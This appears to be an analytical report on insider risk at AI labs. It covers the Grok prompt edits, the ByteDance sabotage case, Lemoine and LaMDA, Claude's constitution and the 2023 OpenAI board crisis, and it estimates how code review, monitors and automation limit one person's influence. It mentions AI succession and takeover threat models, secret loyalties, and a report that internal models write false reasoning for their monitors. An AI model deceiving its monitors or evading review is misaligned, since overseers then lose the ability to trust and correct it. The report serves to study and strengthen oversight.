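Six companies are due to have set up internal safety teams and hired outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies agreed to this in voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump in September. The White House's "SI Force" set the deadline, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

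An auditor could catch the research lead if the job included comparing what the lead did with what he had permission to do. Suppose a lab makes 10,000 changes to its training code in a year and the auditor has time to read 200. A random sample would have a 2% chance of including the edit to the scoring code. If only 400 of the changes affect how the lab scores its models, choosing the 200 from those would raise the chance to 50%. The auditor might still not recognise the edit as sabotage, since a skilled engineer can make sabotage look like a mistake.

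An internal safety team has a better chance, because its members work with the model every day and can ask why a test has disappeared. But they are also easier to get rid of, if Kim's account is true. SpaceX now has to form such a team, which can do little good if Musk's opinion of safety teams is as low as reported.

Neither arrangement would do much to restrain an owner. Auditors check whether a company has followed its rules, and an owner can change the rules first. If he cancels shutdown research through the proper channels, the auditor will find a signed decision and a matching budget. Having an outside auditor did not prevent fraud at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with a law that put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors at public companies and protected employees who reported fraud. Similar rules would make AI auditors harder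 to ignore, particularly if the auditors also had to send their findings to the government. At a company whose owner can replace the directors, only the duty to inform the government would make much difference.

The bills now before Congress would go further. Hashim and colleagues describe three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. This has a great advantage over audits of procedure, because an examiner can find that a model resists shutdown without knowing whether an engineer, an owner or an accident of training made it that way. One of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company released a model. On that description, an owner would not need approval to use a model only inside the company.

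## Cases in which one person changed what a lab built

No public case shows anyone tampering with an AI model to help AI replace humanity. The people in these cases had other reasons, such as loyalty to an owner, anger about computing time or sympathy for a chatbot, and some were doing their jobs. Their cases are evidence of what one person with access can do, but not of who would use that access for AI succession.

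### Grok's instructions about Musk and Trump

In February 2025 several X users noticed that the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which the company let anyone read, told Grok to ignore all sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

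xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. Grok 3, the model concerned, was only about a week old, so the line cannot have been in its prompt for much longer than that. The harm was correspondingly small. For a few days at most, Grok held back unflattering sources about two powerful men.

Babuschkin's account leaves some doubt about how unauthorised the change was, because he also said, according to eWeek, that code reviewers had missed it. If the reviewers saw the edit and let it through, both they and the employee were careless rather than defiant. Babuschkin thought the episode showed that "the system is working as it should". He had a point about open prompts, but strangers on X, rather than xAI's own staff, caught the problem.

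He insisted that Musk was not involved, which may well be true. The employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the new line would help. But employees can guess what an owner would like without being told, and xAI's staff had reason to try. In the same month, the company told Benjamin De Kraker to delete a post that ranked Grok 3 below its rivals or lose his job. Staff could similarly try to please an owner who favoured AI succession.

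### Grok's replies about South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt for the Grok account that answers questions on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or the new name of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. The replies continued for several hours and had apparently stopped by the next day.

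This change did more damage than the February one. Grok spread an inflammatory claim to people who had not asked about it, in the same week that the United States admitted 59 white South Africans as refugees. It also generated text questioning the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. When The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) appeared, xAI had not said whether the same edit had caused this.

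xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had broken its internal policies. Many people came away believing that it had caught a rogue employee, but the evidence for this is thin. The phrase "rogue employee", as quoted in CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions*, comes from Grok, which was replying to xAI's post. A chatbot does not know who edited its prompt unless someone tells it. In the part of the company's statement that Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy* quotes, xAI wrote that "an unauthorized modification was made" and did not mention who had made it. The company did promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which implies that one of them had. It did not answer when CNN asked whether it had suspended or dismissed the person.

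Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa himself. An employee who agreed with him or wanted to please him could have made the change, or Musk could have asked for it. If he did, the influence was sanctioned and xAI's explanation was false. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had wondered since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants meddled with its answers for political reasons. Nobody has published proof that he ordered this change, and outsiders cannot rule it out while the person who made it remains unnamed.

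xAI promised additional checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publication of Grok's prompts on the software site GitHub. It did publish prompts, but they were incomplete. In July 2025 Grok produced a series of antisemitic replies, which xAI blamed on wording in Grok's prompt that encouraged it to offend people who were politically correct. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that this wording had never appeared in the published versions. xAI was apparently copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the published versions could differ from the ones Grok was using.

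xAI's record of its prompts is incomplete, but most of its competitors publish less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was still releasing its prompts regularly that November and that Anthropic published those for its own apps. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading models. If someone at one of those three companies had added the February line, users could have noticed strange answers but would have had no official text to check for the cause.

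### When the owner asks for the change

Musk has also openly had Grok changed. When a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer became "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his, according to WUSF (2025).

To test whether such changes formed a pattern, The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used over time, effectively recreating the older versions. It found that xAI had repeatedly pushed the public version towards conservative answers, sometimes straight after Musk complained, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

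In February, colleagues removed an employee's edit within days, once they learned of it. They did not have the same reason to undo an edit that Musk wanted, because he controls the company and can elect its whole board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a prospectus for investors. Users who disliked the new answer could not report it to xAI as a breach of the rules.

### The ByteDance intern

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of interfering with model training. The intern was a doctoral student on the company's advertising technology team. ByteDance alleges that he tampered with code in one of the team's research projects in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. He has repeatedly denied this, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

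ByteDance dismissed him in August and informed his university, but made no public statement until October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. Posts claimed that he had disrupted training on more than 8,000 of the most advanced graphics chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that the company called such stories exaggerated and said its commercial projects and large language models were unharmed. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reports that ByteDance also said he had no experience with its AI Lab.

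ByteDance had an interest in playing down the damage, but it soon had a reason to emphasise it as well. That November it sued the intern in a Beijing court, seeking a public apology and 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), which Mo and Goh (2024) call an unusually large sum to seek from an intern. Legal experts told Chinese media that the figure was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. It is roughly a tenth of the lowest rumoured loss, so it seems a fair upper estimate of what ByteDance thought it could prove. No judgment appears to have become public.

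If the accusation is true, an intern disrupted a team's work for up to two months. ByteDance's public statements do not explain how it discovered the problem. A review of the intern's talent would not have raised any alarm. He was the lead author of a paper on image generation that reportedly won a top prize that December at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (TechNode, *Sued ex-intern from ByteDance reportedly wins an award*, 2024).

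Spoiling a training project is much easier than steering one, because a saboteur only has to make the work fail. A successionist who wanted a finished model to favour AI rule would have to change its values while keeping it good enough to release, and would need to predict the effect of the change. The ByteDance allegations involve nothing that precise. Crude disruption could still help a successionist who targeted research on how to shut models down, where colleagues might mistake two wasted months for a failed experiment.

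### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine came closer than anyone else in these cases to acting on an AI system's behalf. In autumn 2021, as an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, for discriminatory or hateful language. He talked to it about religion, personhood and its stated fear of being switched off, and became convinced that it was sentient.

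In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" that included parts of these conversations. Google's reviewers told him that the evidence did not support his claim. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. The company put him on paid leave in June for breaching confidentiality. Days later the Washington Post reported his story, and he published an edited transcript online. Google dismissed him in July.

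Lemoine could question LaMDA, report what he found and decide whom to tell. He had no authority over what its training rewarded or whether Google released it, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that he tried to alter or copy it. He wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it and to treat it as an employee rather than as property, but neither demand implies that AI should replace people.

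Lemoine changed almost nothing about LaMDA. Google kept developing it and launched its public chatbot, Bard, with a version of it in March 2023. Before he lost access to his account, Lemoine wrote to about 200 colleagues on a machine-learning mailing list, calling LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asking them to take care of it in his absence. He received no replies, according to The Washington Post.

Lemoine's case shows that sympathy for a model can move an employee to break company rules and risk his job. It also suggests that such sympathy can arise easily, since Lemoine came to it through conversations in which his job was to look for flaws in LaMDA. Today's models converse far better, and lab staff spend much of the working day with them. Google noticed Lemoine because he told others what he believed, including a newspaper. Another employee who came to share his feelings might have access to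 the training code and might change it quietly instead.

### The people who wrote Claude's constitution

A few people at Anthropic have had a far more lasting effect on a model, with the company's approval. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out in more than 20,000 words the character and values the company wants the model to have. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections and helped revise the whole document. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's co-founders, drafted much of the material on Claude's nature and psychology.

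Two other senior figures shaped the work. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, had started the project on Claude's character with Askell in 2023, and Holden Karnofsky gave comments throughout and helped organise support for the document within the company. Anthropic also collected comments from other staff, outside experts and several Claude models. The document's acknowledgements do not list anyone as having given final approval, but the company issued the text as its own policy, and two of the five people credited most prominently are co-founders.

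The constitution affects Claude mainly through training. Anthropic has used versions of this method, called Constitutional AI, since its early models. In the original form, a model criticised its own answers against a list of principles and rewrote them, and developers then trained the model on the improved answers. Next, the model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted the principles better. Developers used those choices to train a scoring model, whose scores became the reward in further training.

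Anthropic now also trains Claude to understand the constitution. Claude uses the text to write practice conversations, produce suitable answers and rank alternatives. Suppose a practice conversation includes a request to delete the logs of Claude's own activity, and one answer complies while another refuses and explains why. If the grader prefers the refusal because of the constitution's guidance on oversight, training makes similar refusals more likely, including in conversations about different systems. One paragraph of the constitution can influence thousands of graded examples in this way.

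In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce long passages of an earlier version of the document. Askell confirmed that the passages were based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained the model on it. Deleting the file would not have removed its influence from that model.

The constitution is close to the opposite of a successionist text on human control. Under it, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development. This priority generally comes before Claude's other ethical judgements when they conflict. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it may not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained. One of the few absolute prohibitions is on helping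 any attempt to kill or disempower most of humanity.

The text also covers hostile insiders. If Claude gets strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, it is supposed to stop helping and become passive. The same applies if the company's official processes engage in extreme misconduct, though even then Claude may not deceive people or resist shutdown. This safeguard works only if Claude can recognise what is happening, and someone who controls its training may be able to control what it learns about that training.

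Anthropic allows for AI systems to gain more independence as people learn to trust them. It writes that giving AIs high-stakes power that nobody can take back would be a much larger step, which requires extreme caution and should wait wherever possible. A successionist could hope that Anthropic will later decide differently, but the passage expresses no wish for AI to succeed humanity.

The influence of such a small group over a model used by millions of people is worth worrying about, whatever its members believe. Askell and her colleagues had to satisfy one another and the company, and anyone can now check the published text. Those checks would make it hard to add a sentence welcoming human extinction. They are less useful against a slight change of emphasis that every reader finds reasonable, because people can disagree honestly about how much independence an AI should have.

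The people who wrote Claude's constitution also cannot be sure that training will produce what it describes. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's agreement with the constitution is weak evidence that the text is right, since Claude agrees partly because of its training. Employees told Mills that the strongest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes write false reasoning for their monitors, which is behaviour the constitution forbids. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's main, generally available models, so a specialised internal model may follow other rules.

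### The OpenAI board

The directors who removed Sam Altman in November 2023 had more formal power than any of Claude's authors, but their decision lasted only five days. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The four who removed Altman were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three directors who did not work at OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

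Sutskever's support was decisive, because the three outsiders made up only half of the board. He later testified that he had sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. On Friday 17 November the four announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave the public no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

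Investors began pressing for Altman's return over the weekend. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the four directors who had fired him, D'Angelo, kept a seat.

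Staff had several reasons to side with Altman. Many trusted him and saw no explanation for his removal, and they were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. The board could dismiss a chief executive but could not make several hundred researchers work for his successor. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable, since they could have continued their work there with plenty of computing power.

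The dispute was about honesty and trust, and nobody involved presented it as a disagreement about AI succession. A board that found proof that its chief executive wanted AI to replace humanity would probably meet less resistance from staff if it published the proof at once. If it gave only a vague statement about candour, employees might defend him without knowing what he had done. Staff pressure would also hinder successionist directors who tried to impose a new chief executive on an unwilling company.

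The lasting effect was the opposite of what Altman's opponents intended. Three of them lost their board seats, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm reviewed the episode and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

### Comparing the cases

| Person or group | Authority | Effect and duration | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI employee, February 2025 | No approval, according to xAI | Slanted Grok's sources for about a week at most | Users read the prompt |
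| Unidentified person at xAI, May 2025 | No approval, according to xAI | Put a political claim into unrelated answers for several hours | Users saw the answers |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 (he denies it) | No approval, according to ByteDance | Disrupted a research project for up to two months | ByteDance has not explained |
| Blake Lemoine, 2022 | Authority to test LaMDA, not to change or release it | No known change to the model | He told executives, then the press |
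| Authors of Claude's constitution | Full company approval | Shapes Claude's values for as long as Anthropic trains on the text | Anthropic published it |
| Four OpenAI directors, 2023 | Legal power to dismiss the chief executive | Removed him for five days | They announced it |

It seems reasonable to conclude from the table that authorised changes last if staff accept them. The table is weaker evidence that unauthorised changes are usually brief, because it could not include any that were never discovered.

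According to Newsday, Golbeck suspected that whoever altered Grok in May had botched the edit, so that the answer appeared far more often than intended. If the instruction had worked only when people asked about South Africa, they would have received the same slanted answer, and many would have assumed it was how the model normally answered. A change made in post-training would have been even harder to spot, because users can't find it by reading the prompt.

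The known cases could make covert changes seem clumsier than they usually are. Suppose, for illustration, that insiders make ten covert changes, two clumsy and eight subtle, and that others discover 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, the public would hear of 1.8 clumsy changes and 0.8 subtle ones, so clumsy changes would make up about 69% of the known cases but only 20% of all cases. Nobody knows the true numbers, and there may have been no subtle changes.

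Companies can also discover a change and keep it to themselves. ByteDance dismissed its intern two months before it said anything in public, and it spoke then because of the rumours. If a lab quietly corrected a model and let the responsible engineer resign, outsiders might never find out.

Motives are even harder to establish from outside. In all three cases of alleged unauthorised change, the public learned about the person's intentions mainly from their employer, which had a reputation to protect. If a company caught an employee tampering with a model to advance AI succession, it could truthfully announce that someone had broken its rules without saying why.

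## How far one insider's influence could reach

How far one person can change a model depends largely on how many others must approve the change and how likely each is to object. Suppose n reviewers independently check an unwanted change, and each catches it with probability q. The change gets through only if all of them miss it, which has probability (1 − q)^n. If three reviewers each catch half of such changes, 12.5% get through.

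| Number of reviewers | Share surviving if each catches 10% | If each catches 50% | If each catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 0.001% |

These figures are probably too optimistic, because colleagues who use the same tests and trust the same people tend to miss the same things. If three reviewers each caught 50% of unwanted changes but all missed the same ones, half would still get through, as with a single reviewer.

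In a milder case, nobody on the team can recognise 40% of unwanted changes, and each reviewer catches five in six of the rest. Each reviewer still catches half of all unwanted changes, but about 40% survive all three reviews. Adding a hundred similar reviewers would hardly reduce that share, but adding one with a different background might.

### Why rank matters more than headcount

If an owner needs no approval (n = 0), an unwanted change they make goes through however good the lab's reviewers are. If eight engineers each submitted one unwanted change to three reviewers, and each reviewer had a 50% chance of catching it, one of the eight changes would get through on average. The reviewers would catch the other seven, and the lab would presumably start asking questions long before the last of them. One successionist owner could therefore do more than eight successionist engineers, so an estimate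 that 1% or 10% of developers hold the view is of little use for judging the danger unless it also covers which jobs they have.

Rank also matters among people below the owner. A research lead may need two signatures where a junior engineer needs three, and the people signing may be inclined to trust the lead or owe him their jobs. If each of the two signers independently blocks only 20% of unwanted changes, 64% get through. A lead also makes broader decisions, such as which kinds of behaviour the lab scores, whereas an engineer might change only one scoring rule.

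Security rules have often been written with junior staff in mind. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies ideas from personnel security to AI, reports that for many years the British government's authority on the subject defined an insider as someone who exploits legitimate access "for unauthorised purposes". An owner who approves his own decision does nothing unauthorised, so that definition leaves out the person who faces the fewest checks. The authority adopted a much broader definition in 2023.

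An owner needs zero approvals, but that figure overstates his power in one respect, because he still needs people to do the work. They can refuse, or threaten to leave as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A single refusal is weaker than a reviewer's veto because the owner can ask somebody else, so staff can stop him only if nearly all of them refuse. If one engineer in three were willing, he would have to ask three on average to find one.

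### Four aims, from easy to very hard

A successionist at a lab might try to speed up development, weaken a safety standard, win more autonomy or rights for AI systems, or build a particular successor.

Speeding up development is the easiest thing for an insider to do, because nearly everyone at a frontier lab is already trying to do it. An executive who brings a launch forward or asks for more chips needs no excuse. But she may not speed development up much, since a company that is already racing has probably taken most of the obvious shortcuts.

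Weakening a safety standard is somewhat harder, because some employees have the job of defending it and California requires the largest labs to follow the safety plans they publish. But the change can still pass as ordinary commercial judgement. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety work, according to 杨, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* ("Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research"). Moving one percentage point elsewhere would cut the safety work by about a sixth but would look like a minor adjustment on a budget sheet. Somebody worried about a late product could propose the same thing. If three reviewers each independently objected to 5% of such proposals, 86% would pass.

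An insider who wants AI autonomy or rights has to argue for them openly, since a company is unlikely to let its models refuse shutdown without a discussion. The proposal may also cost the company money, so the insider would struggle to pass it off as a commercial decision. A lab that treated everyone who made the argument as a saboteur would be less likely to find out whether any of them were right. It could also accept part of the case, for example by banning cruelty to models without giving them a right to resist correction.

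Building a particular kind of successor is by far the hardest thing for one insider to bring about. Suppose an engineer wants an AI that is conscious, curious and kinder than people. She would first need a way to tell whether a model was conscious, which nobody has. Alignment methods would then have to give the model those traits and preserve them through later training. Dozens of colleagues, most of whom wouldn't share her goal, would have to prepare data, run the training and approve the results. If the plan had ten necessary steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, it would succeed about 11% of the time.

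How much a successionist has to do therefore depends on which successors he would accept. If he wants a worthy successor in Faggella's sense, he has reasons to support alignment research and to dislike haste, at least until that successor is ready. Successionists who would accept almost any superintelligence may well be the most dangerous, because they need only help remove obstacles, which is much easier to do and much harder for colleagues to recognise.

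### Why a single person might matter

A frontier lab may employ thousands of people, but only a few decide what post-training rewards or what goes into a model's behavioural rules. Engineers also have little reason to rebuild a data filter or scoring program that works, so it may shape several models after its author has left.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raises a more worrying possibility, that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. If a fault appeared in 1% of a model's decisions and that share grew by half with each generation, it would reach nearly 8% after five generations. Nobody knows whether faults would grow like this, and they could also shrink, since labs test each new model and correct some of the faults they find.

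Successionists could also help one another without conspiring, because their motives need not match, as *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* points out. An egoist who wants the profits and a colleague who regards AI systems as humanity's children can both support a faster release, and neither has to explain why.

The review calculation suggests that sympathetic reviewers matter little if they are scattered. Suppose a tenth of all reviewers would let a successionist's change through on purpose, while the rest catch half of such changes. Reviewers would then let through 55% of these changes on average, and 16.6% would pass three reviews, up from 12.5% with no sympathisers. If only 1% of reviewers were sympathisers, the figure would be 12.9%. But if all three reviewers were sympathisers, every change would get through. A lab can guard against that fairly easily by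 drawing some reviewers at random from other teams, which also helps with shared blind spots.

A successionist could also ally with people who don't share his views. A manager who only wants to beat a competitor would vote for the same release, and there are probably many more such managers than successionists. That gives the successionist plenty of allies, but it also means the release might have happened without him.

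### Rivals and replacements

One person's influence is the difference between what happens with her in the job and what would have happened without her. Suppose a lab expects to finish a powerful model in August, and a rival will finish a similar one in June. If a research director saves her lab two months, it catches up, but the world gets the technology no sooner. Saving two months at the leading lab would give everyone the technology sooner. The trailing lab's director could still speed things up somewhat if the rival heard about her progress and hurried.

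Staff are often replaceable. Anthropic says that AI rarely advances through sudden inspiration and that paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Many people can do that work, so a lab that lost or hired one successionist would probably keep producing similar models at a similar speed.

Anthropic similarly argues that if one lab paused on its own, it would change which lab was in front but achieve much less than an agreed pause. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it justifies carrying on, but the conclusion is hard to dismiss. If a whole lab can do so little to slow the field by stopping, one of its employees can hardly do much to speed it up.

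Competition may also bring about what a successionist wants without anyone's deliberate help. In 2024, Critch put the chance of human extinction through losing control of an early, very capable AI at about 35%, and the chance of extinction through the slower spread of the machine economy at a further 50%. On those estimates, more than half of the risk comes from the slower process, which doesn't require a saboteur at any lab. The minority who tolerate it could be mostly executives and customers who never thought about succession and bought the cheaper service.

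These arguments are strong on the pace of AI development but weaker on a model's character. Customers will pay for a more capable model, so rivals have to match each other's capabilities. They have less reason to match each other's views on what an AI should value or whether it should accept being switched off. If equally able writers had replaced the small group behind Claude's constitution, Claude might have been just as good at programming but had different priorities. An insider is therefore most likely to make a lasting difference on questions the labs don't compete over.

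How much one insider can change safety standards depends on what other labs do. The first person to drop an expensive test changes little if every lab is about to drop it anyway. But if other labs are copying the strictest lab, a director who weakens its standard could weaken theirs too.

### Fewer people directing more work

Automation is changing how much work each person at a lab controls. In January 2026, leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI wrote all of their code (Nolan, 2026). By that spring, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

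By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026). Leading a task meant that Claude did most of it from high-level instructions while people supervised, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were working at the company at any one time.

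The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. From this, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI speeds up each researcher:

1. Models improve through extra training compute and through better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
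2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power has not sped up, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to about ten.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind the result.

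Even if the estimate is right, a successionist researcher does not gain ten times as much influence over her lab. If all 1,000 researchers at a lab direct ten times as much work, each still directs a thousandth of it. Her share grows only if the lab needs fewer people or lets fewer of them make the important choices.

The greater change is that carrying out a decision now takes fewer colleagues. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance lost by relying on the weaker supervisor. The agents recovered 97%, although their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment.

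Before AI agents, a research lead with a bad idea would have needed perhaps nine colleagues to carry it out, any of whom could ask what the work was for. If each independently had a 10% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that nobody did was about 39%. When agents replace all nine, that informal check disappears unless the agents object. Claude is supposed to stop helping with unauthorised training if it recognises what is happening. But thousands of agents running on one model are closer to one reviewer than to thousands, because they are likely to miss the same things.

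A lab's owner would gain the most influence if AI models could train their successors. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An owner with such a model would no longer depend on hundreds of researchers who might walk out. AI Frontiers welcomes labs' declining need for individual talent as an opportunity for government, but that decline would also let an owner ignore everyone else's objections. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) urges researchers to develop defences against AI models that secretly serve one person or organisation.

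### Whether automated checks can keep up

Automated review can also catch changes that people miss. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before engineers merge them. Anthropic tested it on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found it would have caught about a third. Those bugs had already got past the company's engineers, so the figure measures what the tool adds to human review. If it caught the same share of deliberate changes, the 12.5% that get past three human reviewers would fall to about 8%.

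Human reviewers may get worse in the meantime, however. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck now that engineers submit so much more code. If each hurried reviewer caught only 20% of unwanted changes, 51% would get past three reviewers, and 34% would also get past the automated reviewer. The lab would end up with nearly three times as many unwanted changes despite the added check. Nobody has published how often reviewers catch deliberate changes, which are likely to be harder to spot than honest mistakes.

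Anthropic also monitors its agents' decisions. 杨 reports that in August the company's systems blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is roughly 700 a day, few enough for a small team to review. The figure does not include any harmful decisions the monitors missed, and it does not show whether any of the blocked ones began with a person's instructions.

People who supervise agents may also defer to them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. In 86% of cases, the analysts chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. This suggests that whoever sets an agent's default preferences could influence many experts at once, each of whom would believe the decision was their own. If each reviewer had a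 50% chance of missing a problem, three independent reviewers would all miss it 12.5% of the time, but three who consulted the same agent might share its blind spot and all miss it closer to 50% of the time. The analysts' decisions were of a kind that often has more than one reasonable answer, however, so the trial doesn't show that they would have followed the agent into an obvious mistake.

Reviewers from outside the company would be more independent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Because they would work for other employers, a research director could not fire them for asking awkward questions, and they might have different blind spots. But Anthropic would still decide which evaluators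 to admit, and if it could redact their reports, as it could with METR's assessment, they might find a problem and not be free to describe it.
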